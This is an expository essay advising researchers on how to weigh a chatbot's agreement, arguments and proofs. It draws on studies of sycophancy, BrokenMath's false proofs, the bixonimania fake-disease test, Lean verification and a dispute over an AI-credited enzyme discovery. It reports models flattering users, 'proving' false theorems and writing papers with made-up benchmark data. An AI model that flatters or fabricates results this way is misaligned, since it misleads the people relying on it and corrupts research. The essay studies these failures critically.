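Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so false certainty requires 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones. By the standard formula for a random walk, the chance of this is below 1% with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). In the simulations, the rate rose with π. It was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached 50% at π = 1, where the chatbot always backs the side she voiced first. A chatbot that made up reports at random, without regard to her opinion, also caused false certainty, but less often at every value of π above zero.

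When Chandra and colleagues stopped the chatbot from making things up, false certainty became less common, but its rate still rose with π. In their model, each of two facts has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so an impartial chatbot would report a misleading fact 40% of the time. When the user voices the wrong opinion, a flattering chatbot can support it with a true fact whenever at least one of the two points the wrong way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). So with a chatbot that always flatters, a wrong belief tends to grow stronger even though every report is true. A researcher is in a similar position if the studies her model cites are all genuine but all support her view.

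The other remedy is to warn the user. She then knows how the chatbot works but not how often it flatters her (π), so she has to estimate π while answering the question. If the chatbot nearly always flatters her, she soon notices and stops learning from it. If it flatters her less often, some of its reports are honest and deserve weight, but she can't tell which. Her rate of false certainty was much lower than the unwarned user's, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 it was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Combining the two remedies did not remove the effect either. The warned user did worse with a chatbot confined to true facts than with one that could invent them, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention.

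Although the warning is not a complete cure, it does limit the risk of false confidence. A user who starts at even odds and reasons correctly about her source has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false. This limit is a general result in probability, and here it holds on average over the values of π she considered possible. For the unwarned user, the rate can reach 50% because she is wrong about how the chatbot selects its reports.

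A simulation like this can show that false certainty doesn't require stupidity or wishful thinking, but not how often real people end up falsely certain. Chandra and colleagues chose the parameters themselves, and their suggestion that π is 50–70% for leading models rests on the dated SycEval figures discussed earlier. They describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but a real researcher can open a paper, ask a colleague or run a test after the third round, and the ideal reasoner can't.

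### Experiments with people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots make people surer of themselves. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, a 25% increase. They also trusted it more, and participants often described such chatbots as objective or fair. In two further experiments, which used imagined quarrels and a single written reply, the increases were 62% and 43%, so the effect doesn't require a long conversation.

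These were personal conflicts, though, and nobody can test who was right in a quarrel the way a researcher can test her thesis. The study also had no neutral chatbot, so the disapproving one may have caused some of the gap by making people less sure.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used topics closer to a debatable thesis, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Their 200 participants discussed each topic for an average of 3.4 exchanges. Confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between an ordinary chatbot, two sycophantic ones and one told to put accuracy before agreement. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot and 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the overall test for differences in how often confidence fell narrowly missed significance after correction.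 Because every participant talked to a chatbot, part of the rise may have come from thinking about the topic for a few minutes.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who had no chat, and its results are more encouraging. About 1,500 people made choices in a range of economic tasks, after saying which way they were leaning. An ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. But it moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and where a task had a correct answer it reduced their errors by 0.12. Presumably the other 38% included things they hadn't thought of. People also became more certain, so a rise in confidence during a chat is not always a mistake.

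When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the share of favourable considerations rose to 77% and the moderating effect disappeared. Certainty rose more than with the ordinary chatbot and errors fell less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. I expect research on a new thesis to go less well than these tasks did.

 The chatbot could often work out the right answer to a textbook problem, whereas nobody yet knows the answer to hers.

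### How the model's replies change

The model's replies also tend to become more agreeable as a conversation goes on. *FIGS* (2026) tested models in conversations where pressure and flattery build over five user turns. Only 6% of the sycophantic failures came in the first reply, compared with the 20% expected if they were spread evenly. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 2.53% of single-turn medical exchanges and 6.99% of longer ones, although one of its five models stayed below 1% in both. In 44% of a sample of 300 conversations from *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, the model's verdict did not match the simulated user's position at the start but did at the end.

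A long conversation may raise confidence partly because the model's earlier agreement is now in its input. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A user's delusional messages had a strong but brief statistical influence on the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's own delusional messages influenced its later replies for longer. This influence took about 2.5 of the chatbot's turns to fall by half, and it was the largest over whole conversations. These correlations come from a small group of people who had come to serious harm, so they only suggest what may happen in research chats.

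The content of the earlier conversation may matter more than its length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes 80,433 trials by Prasad, not yet peer-reviewed, in which the conversation's lean towards agreement or correction made a larger difference than how long it was.

### What to write down, when to stop and when to start again

Before opening the chat, the researcher should write down her thesis, how likely she thinks it is, and what result would change her mind. For the thesis about hedging, she might write "70%, but below 30% if the error rates are equal over 500 questions." Without this record, she will find it hard to tell later how much the conversation has changed her view.

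During the chat she can keep a list of things she has learned that she could check without the model, such as a published test or a flaw in her definition of hedging. At the end, she should change her 70% only for items that she has checked. If the list is empty, the figure should still be 70%, however much more convincing the thesis now feels. (A detailed explanation can make a claim feel more likely without being evidence for it, which is a separate problem.)

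She can also use the list to decide when to stop discussing whether the thesis is true. Once several replies in a row have added nothing to the list, further conversation will probably do little except raise her confidence. She can keep using the model to tidy her prose, as long as she doesn't count its enthusiastic replies as support for the thesis.

A fresh conversation makes sense whenever she wants the model's judgement after it has endorsed the thesis or after she has argued with it. She should switch off saved memory, if the product has it, and avoid pasting in a summary of the old chat, since either could bring the earlier agreement back into the input. Starting fresh removes one source of pressure on the reply, but she would still be asking the same model, so a second endorsement would not be independent of the first. None of these experiments tested such habits on working researchers,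 so the case for them rests on the mechanism and on how little effort they take.

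## Why a well-developed argument from a model still has to be checked

The researcher may accept that the model's agreement is not evidence and still be impressed by its three paragraphs on why hedged answers go wrong. The paragraphs contain reasons, and a reason can be good whatever its source. Whether these reasons should persuade her depends on how she uses them.

### Direct and indirect support

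Goldman distinguished between following an argument, which he called direct argumentative justification, and being impressed by it, which he called indirect argumentative justification. The second kind is for a listener who can't assess the premises and so assesses the performance. Suppose two experts debate in front of a layperson, and one rebuts every point the other makes, while the other rebuts none. The layperson may reasonably infer that the first expert knows the subject better, and therefore that his conclusion is more likely to be true.

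Goldman called quickness and smoothness in answering objections "problematic indicators" of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can answer that way without having the knowledge. He cited the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it, as they do in adversarial courts. Goldman did allow that quick, smooth answers could be a further sign of expertise, since the speaker may have met the objections before and thought them through.

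Smoothness is even weaker evidence when it comes from a model. Most people find it hard to improvise an orderly explanation of something they have never studied, so a person's fluency is some sign of knowledge, but a model writes orderly explanations of nearly anything at about the same speed. Brewer's point about the market also applies, because developers train models towards answers that people rate highly, and raters probably like polish. Success in debate is a better sign, but the researcher's chat lacks it because nobody argued the other side. A model that can rebut her objections to the thesis might have rebutted her arguments for it just as easily.

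That leaves direct justification, which requires the researcher to check the premises. Goldman called a statement esoteric if only specialists can tell whether it is true. The researcher is a specialist in her own subject, so she is better placed to judge such statements than Goldman's layperson. But a model's argument can include claims from other fields, such as how training affects a model's choice of words, and she may be a novice in those fields without noticing it.

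### An argument for the opposite thesis

In the model's explanation, hard questions leave it with several competing answers, which lead to hedged wording. One can also argue the opposite, that hedged answers are *less* likely to be wrong. Popular misconceptions appear often in the training text, mostly without qualification, so a model repeats them without hedging. Qualified statements tend to come from careful writers, who are more often right. Developers also train models to hedge on medical and legal questions, including those they answer well.

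This argument seems about as good as the first one, and a model would have written it just as readily for a researcher who believed it. Suppose a model produces a convincing argument for 95% of the true theses people bring to it and 90% of the false ones. The existence of a convincing argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, as low as the model's agreement had in the earlier example. The figures are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. The better a model is at arguing for false theses, the less its ability to argue for this one shows. (A researcher can ask for both arguments and compare them, which a later section turns into a test.)

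The individual reasons may still be useful. For example, someone could measure whether "popular misconceptions appear mostly without qualification" in text. If they do, that bears on her thesis, and she would be relying on the measurement rather than on the model.

### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics is a good subject for measuring how often models argue for false claims, because a statement can be known to be false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) started from problems set in school mathematics competitions in 2025. A model turned each problem into a false but plausible statement, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad refined the statements and threw out the obviously false ones. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest areas a certain hexagon can have. The altered version was to prove that the difference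 is 40, which is wrong.

The team gave ten models 504 such statements and counted how often each model supplied a "proof" instead of noticing or repairing the error. Another model classified the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250. The table gives the results for four of the ten models. The figures in its last column rest on three assumptions: half of the theorems a reader brings are true, the model always offers a proof of a true one, and the reader can't check the proof.

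| Model | False theorems "proved" | 50% becomes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 73% |
| Grok-4 | 43.4% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 59% |

A proof from GPT-5 was therefore some evidence for the theorem, even to a reader who couldn't follow it, but much weaker evidence than people usually take a proof to be. It was weaker still when the problem was too hard for GPT-5 to solve. Among the questions that called for a full proof, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, though two hardly changed. An unsettled research thesis is more like the problems a model can't solve.

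When Petrov and colleagues also edited some conversations so that the false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion, false proofs became more common, by up to 15.6 percentage points. This is a worry for a researcher who accepts a model's refinement of her thesis and then asks the same model to defend it.

Telling the model to check the statement before proving it sometimes helped a good deal, cutting DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34.1 points, but nothing the team tried removed the problem. Having a model write four answers and then select the best lowered the rate by only 5.4 points for one model and 8.6 for another, because the model often selected a false proof over an answer that identified the error.

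These rates may not apply to research today. The study appeared in October 2025, so it included no models released after that. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to offer proofs of fewer false ones (the correlation was −0.62), so current models would probably do better on this set. The problems are also well below research level. Asking a model to prove something implies that it is true, so some of these failures may come from following the instruction too literally. That explanation hardly matters to a researcher, since asking a model to "write my discussion section" carries the same implication.

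### An invented disease and made-up results

Outside mathematics, a model's false explanation may rest on false text that somebody else wrote. A researcher named Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania to test chatbots. In 2025, several popular chatbots might have told someone whose eyes were sore and itchy after too much screen time that they had it, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The information came from fake papers that Thunström's team had put online, as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* also recounts.

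An extract on Mind Matters, a news site, lists some of the obvious signs that the papers were fake. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", the disease's name ended in "-mania", a suffix used in psychiatry and not for eye disease, and the text included the sentence "this entire paper is made up." Even so, three researchers in India cited the papers as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, which later retracted their article. Walker (2026), in *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, quotes another researcher, Omar, who found that models make mistakes more often when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it.

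The demonstration used only a few chatbots, so it doesn't establish how often they make this mistake, and newer models may well recognise the disease's name from the publicity. It also tests something different from BrokenMath, as the chatbots had a source for the disease but failed to evaluate its contents. A researcher who reads "studies have shown" in a model's argument faces the same risk, because a fluent summary reads the same whether the study behind it is sound or absurd.

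Models will also write up research that nobody has done. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg tested 13 models with requests that ranged from an amateur's questions about gravity to plain fraud. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that Grok-4 resisted some prompts but then, when asked for a machine-learning paper with made-up benchmark results, wrote one with fake data. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once. In longer exchanges with simple follow-ups such as "can you tell me more", every model helped with at least some requests, although "help" could mean only giving useful information. The work has not been peer reviewed, and a model judged the answers.

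Rates differ a lot between models. In Anthropic's own test, which used a stricter criterion, Claude Opus 4.6 generated content that someone could use fraudulently about 1% of the time, compared with over 30% for Grok-3. But such refusals depend on the model recognising bad intent. The researcher has honest intentions and states them, so her request will not look like fraud even if her thesis is false.

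### The cost of added detail

A bare thesis is easier to be right about than a thesis with a story attached, because every part of the story is another thing that could be false. The model's account of hedging contains roughly these steps:

1. Hard questions leave the model with several competing answers.
2. Something inside the model registers the competition.
3. This signal leads to hedged wording.
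4. Later training leaves the link between signal and wording intact.
5. Hedges that come from politeness or caution are too rare to hide the pattern.

Suppose the researcher looks into each step and thinks it 85% probable, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is the product:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.44

So the whole account is more likely wrong than right, although she would bet on any single step. With ten steps of the same quality, the chance that all of them are right would be about 20%. For five steps to have an 85% chance of all being right, each would need a chance of nearly 97%.

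People are bad at noticing that extra detail can make a claim more convincing without making it more probable. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active young woman named Linda. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the extra detail fitted the description and made a better story. A model writes its elaboration to fit the thesis, so the elaboration usually fits very well and can persuade readers in the same way.

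The 44% is the probability that the whole explanation is right, but her thesis could be true for some other reason. If the thesis is certain when all five steps hold and 50% probable when any of them fails, its probability is 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.50, or 72%. If she had taken the whole explanation to be 85% probable because each step was, she would have arrived at 92.5% for the thesis. She could put "Hedged answers are wrong more often" at 72%, but if she adds "because competing answers produce hedged wording" and the rest of the explanation, she should put the whole claim at 44%.

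When the reasons are alternatives rather than links in a chain, so that any one of them would be enough to establish the thesis, each additional reason can only help. A model's prose often uses "moreover" to join steps that depend on each other, which makes them look like separate reasons, so it is worth working out which kind of argument it is before counting its points.

### Explaining a claim and coming to believe it

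Explaining a claim can also make people believe it, whether or not the explanation is good. In 1980 the psychologists Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave some students case histories suggesting that people who like taking risks make better firefighters, and gave others case histories suggesting that they make worse ones. The students tended to keep the belief even after the researchers told them the cases were fictitious, and those who had written an explanation of the connection held on to it more firmly.

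Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). People who had explained or imagined an outcome generally became more confident that it would happen. Koehler argued that people have to treat a hypothesis as true for a while to explain it, and that this affects how they see the evidence and what further evidence they look for. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people became less biased towards an outcome if they also explained a plausible alternative.

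The participants in those experiments mostly came up with the explanations themselves, whereas the researcher reads one from a model. She may be less affected because she is only reading, or more affected because the model's explanation is better than hers would have been. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It tested people's trust in models' answers to questions with known solutions, and found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the added length didn't make it more accurate. Because the study measured trust in single answers, it doesn't show how much a discussion section would sway the researcher who asked for it.

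### What elaboration can contribute

What a model writes in support of a researcher's thesis can still be useful, because working out the consequences of an idea is a large part of research and models are good at it. For instance, if competing answers cause hedging, then when a model is asked each question twenty times, its answers should vary more on the questions where it hedges. The researcher might not have thought of this prediction, but she has to test it before she has any evidence. She can do that in an afternoon, and if the answers are no more varied, that counts against the explanation.

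A correct proof goes further, because it supports its conclusion without new data and regardless of who wrote it. A reader who has followed every step has direct justification in Goldman's sense, so the author's habit of agreeing with people no longer matters. But it is difficult to find out whether a proof is correct. OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026 and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

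Software can now do some of this checking. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so a proof passes or fails regardless of how well it reads. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model using a fixed procedure. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI included Lean versions of about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). It warned that some of the results without one could contain errors, and called the collection raw research data.

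A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

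The three withdrawals out of 722 can't be used to estimate the error rate, because a day is too short to read that much mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to have errors, perhaps serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that lack Lean verification, and he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven of them notable and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

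How well a manuscript is written doesn't show whether its mathematics is correct. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the released manuscripts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But an unreadable paper whose theorem has passed Lean is better supported than an elegant one that nobody has checked. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the high-profile results, described it as "a serious hallucination". That verdict may be right, but it is also fluent model output that an expert would have to check.

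### What a machine-checked proof covers

Lean checks the statement and proof written in Lean, but not whether they match the paper. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, and published Lean code alongside the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the code often assumes stronger limits on how fast certain functions can change than the corresponding passages of OpenAI's paper do. Lean had therefore checked a somewhat different argument, which doesn't guarantee that the one in the paper is correct.

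This is unlikely to sink the result. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. So there may be good grounds for the theorem and, as yet, weaker ones for the paper. (The Cambridge paper adds that GPT-6 Astra shares its authors' concern about one lemma. Readers can do better by setting the lemma beside the code.)

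The formal statement can also differ from what was announced. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and linked the result to another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile post on a Columbia University mathematics site, objects that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. If the post is right, the press release could be misleading even if the logic is flawless. Someone has to read the formal statement and check whether it matches the claim made in prose.

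Few theses outside mathematics can be checked in Lean, but the same mismatch can arise with an ordinary experiment. If the researcher runs her 500 questions and the hedged answers are wrong more often, she has evidence that hedging correlates with error for that model and that kind of question. The model's three paragraphs about competing answers contain a larger claim, which her count doesn't test.

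## Getting a judgement from a model that carries some weight

Counting the errors in 500 answers takes time, so the researcher may first want some idea of whether her thesis is likely to hold up. A model's opinion could help if it depends on whether the thesis is true rather than on whether she believes it. So she should start with a blind question, worded so that the model can't tell which answer she favours.

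The question "Why are a chat model's hedged answers wrong more often?" isn't blind, because it assumes the thesis. A blind version would describe the planned count and ask for three probabilities: that hedged answers will have a higher error rate than the other answers, a lower one, or about the same one. She would ask it in a fresh chat, with saved memory off and no draft attached.

Even a blinded, unbiased model may be unable to tell true theses from false ones, so a researcher needs a record of how often it has been right on similar questions to know how far to move her odds. The model must also not have seen the result already, or its answer will repeat old evidence rather than predict the result.

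### Predicting results the model has not seen

Some of the best evidence that models can do this comes from BrainBench, a test that Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published in 2024. Each of its 200 items pairs the real abstract of a recent neuroscience paper with a version in which neuroscientists altered the results. The models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time, against 63.4% for human experts and 50% for guessing. A model's choice would therefore raise even odds to about 4.4 to 1, and an expert's would raise them to about 1.7 to 1.

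Luo and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each of the two texts and counted the more probable one as the model's choice. They did not ask for an opinion, so there was no user for the model to agree with.

In the same year, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the questions in 70 American survey experiments as if it were the participants. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. For experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90, so memory can't explain the result. But the predicted effects could still be the wrong size, because the correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were twice the true effect. Treating simulated responses as research data also raises separate problems.

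These results are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones in both studies. Rerunning BrainBench on a current model wouldn't settle much, since that model has probably been trained on the original papers. Questions about future events avoid this problem. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its best human forecasters were still slightly ahead of the best models, and models have improved a good deal in the year since.

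It is also unclear how far any such record applies to the researcher's question. In BrainBench, a model picks which of two results appeared in a journal, and journals prefer results that worked. A model could do well partly by picking the result that looks more publishable, which wouldn't help with a thesis nobody has tested.

### A record on flawed methods

Researchers often ask a model whether a study's methods are sound. In a more recent study, *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) tested this kind of judgement. They prepared ten excerpts from clinical methods sections, each with one major flaw, and ten matching excerpts with the flaw corrected. They sent all twenty to models from OpenAI and Anthropic many times, varying the wording and the user's claimed expertise.

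The models endorsed the flawed excerpts as sound in only 3 of 2,100 responses. But Anthropic's model also recommended major revision in 14.5% of its responses to the corrected excerpts, and OpenAI's did so in 48.8%.

Here a favourable verdict is strong evidence. OpenAI's model endorsed 0.29% of flawed excerpts, so even if it had endorsed only 10% of the corrected ones, the likelihood ratio would be about 35. An unfavourable verdict is much weaker evidence. By the upper limit explained earlier, the ratio for "major revision" is at most 1 / 0.145, or 6.9, for Anthropic's model and 1 / 0.488, or 2.0, for OpenAI's. If an excerpt had a 50% chance of being flawed, a "major revision" verdict would raise that chance to at most 87% if it came from Anthropic's model and 67% if it came from OpenAI's.

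This reverses the invented example earlier, where agreement was nearly worthless and disagreement was more informative. A user who believed that models generally flatter people would have trusted the wrong verdicts. Claiming expertise made no difference. When the user sounded very confident, the models were, if anything, more likely to demand revision of a sound excerpt, although the overall effect of wording was not significant.

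The study is a preprint with only ten pairs of excerpts, and a single planted flaw may be easier to spot than the faults in real research. Some of the "corrected" excerpts may also have had real weaknesses that nobody planned. A request for a structured review also invites more criticism than "what do you think of my idea?" Results differed even between the same company's products, with far more unwarranted calls for revision in the consumer apps than through the programming interface. A model's record therefore applies to a particular product and kind of request.

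### How a question stops being blind

People mostly ask about effects they suspect, so even a neutral-sounding question like "Are hedged answers wrong more often?" can reveal the asker's opinion. The researcher could ask that question in one fresh chat and "Are hedged answers wrong less often?" in another, requesting a probability each time. If the answers are 75% and 60%, they add up to 135%. Hedged answers can't be wrong both more often and less often, so the total should be at most 100%, and the wording must have affected at least one answer.

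Context can also reveal what the researcher hopes to find. A pasted methods section usually does, and so does a term she has coined for the effect. Saved memory and past chats can too, however carefully she words the question. Using someone else's account, or an API that adds nothing to the prompt, is safer than using her own account.

The result may also be available to the model already. If a published paper reports error rates for hedged answers, the model might be repeating them. The researcher can turn off web search when she wants a prediction, but she can't remove anything from the training text. If she uploaded a pilot count last month and the product can search old chats, this month's "prediction" may repeat her own numbers. It is harder to find out whether uploaded material could also reach a later model through training, as a dispute in September 2026 showed.

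### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had found an uncharacterised biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* relays the company's account of how this happened. Anthropic's scientists told Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents (running copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks) worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic named the systems array-associated reverse transcriptases (ARTs) and said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

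Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He told the New York Times, in an article The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about them with Claude. Claude's agents had retrieved data from a 2022 experiment to show that infected microbes make a lot of the RNA in question. Mestre said his group had analysed the same data a year earlier and shared that unpublished work with Claude too. The New York Times reviewed his messages and files, which seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research.

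Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and it claimed that only the pattern beside the enzyme was new. Mestre says his group had found that same pattern more than a year before.

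Mestre doesn't claim to have proof that Anthropic used his work. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he said he thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* goes further, saying the model could only have got the information from his private drafts. That seems too strong. The Irish Times mentions a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes he found, and quotes the bioengineer Seth Shipman saying that many people in the field knew about these systems. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so some of this knowledge could have reached the model or Anthropic's scientists without anyone reading a private chat.

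How far Claude's finding supports Mestre's depends on which of the three explanations is right. If Claude found the pattern unaided, two groups reached it separately, and each has more reason to think it is real. If his drafts reached the model, its finding only repeats his, much like a reply from Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. If scientists who knew what to look for steered the search, the finding confirms only what they left the agents to work out. Anthropic's report did not give the exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Even if Claude worked unaided, both groups relied on the same 2022 experiment for the RNA, and a fault in that experiment would mislead them both.

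None of this settles whether the pattern exists, but other biologists can check for it in the DNA sequences. Nobody has yet shown what the system does.

A similar dispute followed OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, when a mathematician working on the problem alleged that the company may have exploited his group's input. In an editorial for a family of medical journals, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) note that both companies deny the allegations, but say the cases have left researchers uneasy about what happens to material they share. A researcher who wants a blind prediction later has another reason to be careful, and should get the prediction before she puts the result into any chat.

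### Asking several models

Since one model's verdict may be weak, the obvious remedy is to ask several and see whether they agree. How much this helps depends on how far their mistakes coincide. Suppose n models each estimate some quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors average out to zero), and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the error in their average is then

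σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × r] / n

With independent errors r is 0, and the variance is σ² / n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent models that would do as well as these n:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 come to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent opinions.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | Upper limit |
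|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The limit is 1 / r, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a thousand models would provide less evidence than two independent ones. The formula applies to averaged estimates and doesn't give the likelihood ratio of a unanimous vote, but shared errors weaken a vote for the same reason.

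The 0.6 is an assumption and is easily confused with a published figure of 60%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% on the other (349 models). Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 33% and 13%. So models clearly share mistakes, but the 60% is an agreement rate, not a correlation.

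Two models can often give the same answer when both are wrong, even if one being wrong makes the other no more likely to be wrong. Suppose each model gets 20% of questions wrong, and these errors are uncorrelated. Both are then wrong on 4% of questions. If each of those questions has one tempting wrong option, both models may choose it every time, which makes their agreement rate when both are wrong 100%. Now suppose two models fail on exactly the same questions, so the correlation is perfect, but pick at random among three wrong options. When both are wrong, they agree a third of the time, which is no more than chance.

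Kim and colleagues measured a correlation in a different task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They treated a human rating as correct and calculated how strongly the models' deviations from it were correlated. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65, which would make five models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The 0.65 probably overstates shared model error somewhat. If the human rater misjudged a résumé, every model's deviation shifts in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if the models were right.

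Picking models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they can still make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and, where the data recorded it, architecture. A researcher who picks the five most accurate models may therefore be picking the ones whose errors are most similar.

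Asking one model the same question many times is weaker still. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computing course, who put each question to a model 50 times. On a set of hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the figure was 52%, only slightly higher. For a smaller model that had to reason step by step, accuracy rose from 58% to 72% at the same level of agreement. Agreement can therefore be informative, but the degree depends on the model, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. In an exploratory check, Ding also found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

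Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to use how models write to predict which pairs make the same mistakes, which could help a researcher choose models that fail differently. A compression program shortens a file by reusing patterns that repeat in it, so if two models' answers shrink a lot more when compressed together than apart, they have patterns in common. They corrected this measure for how often each character appears, applied it to 38 models and then looked at the same models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks.

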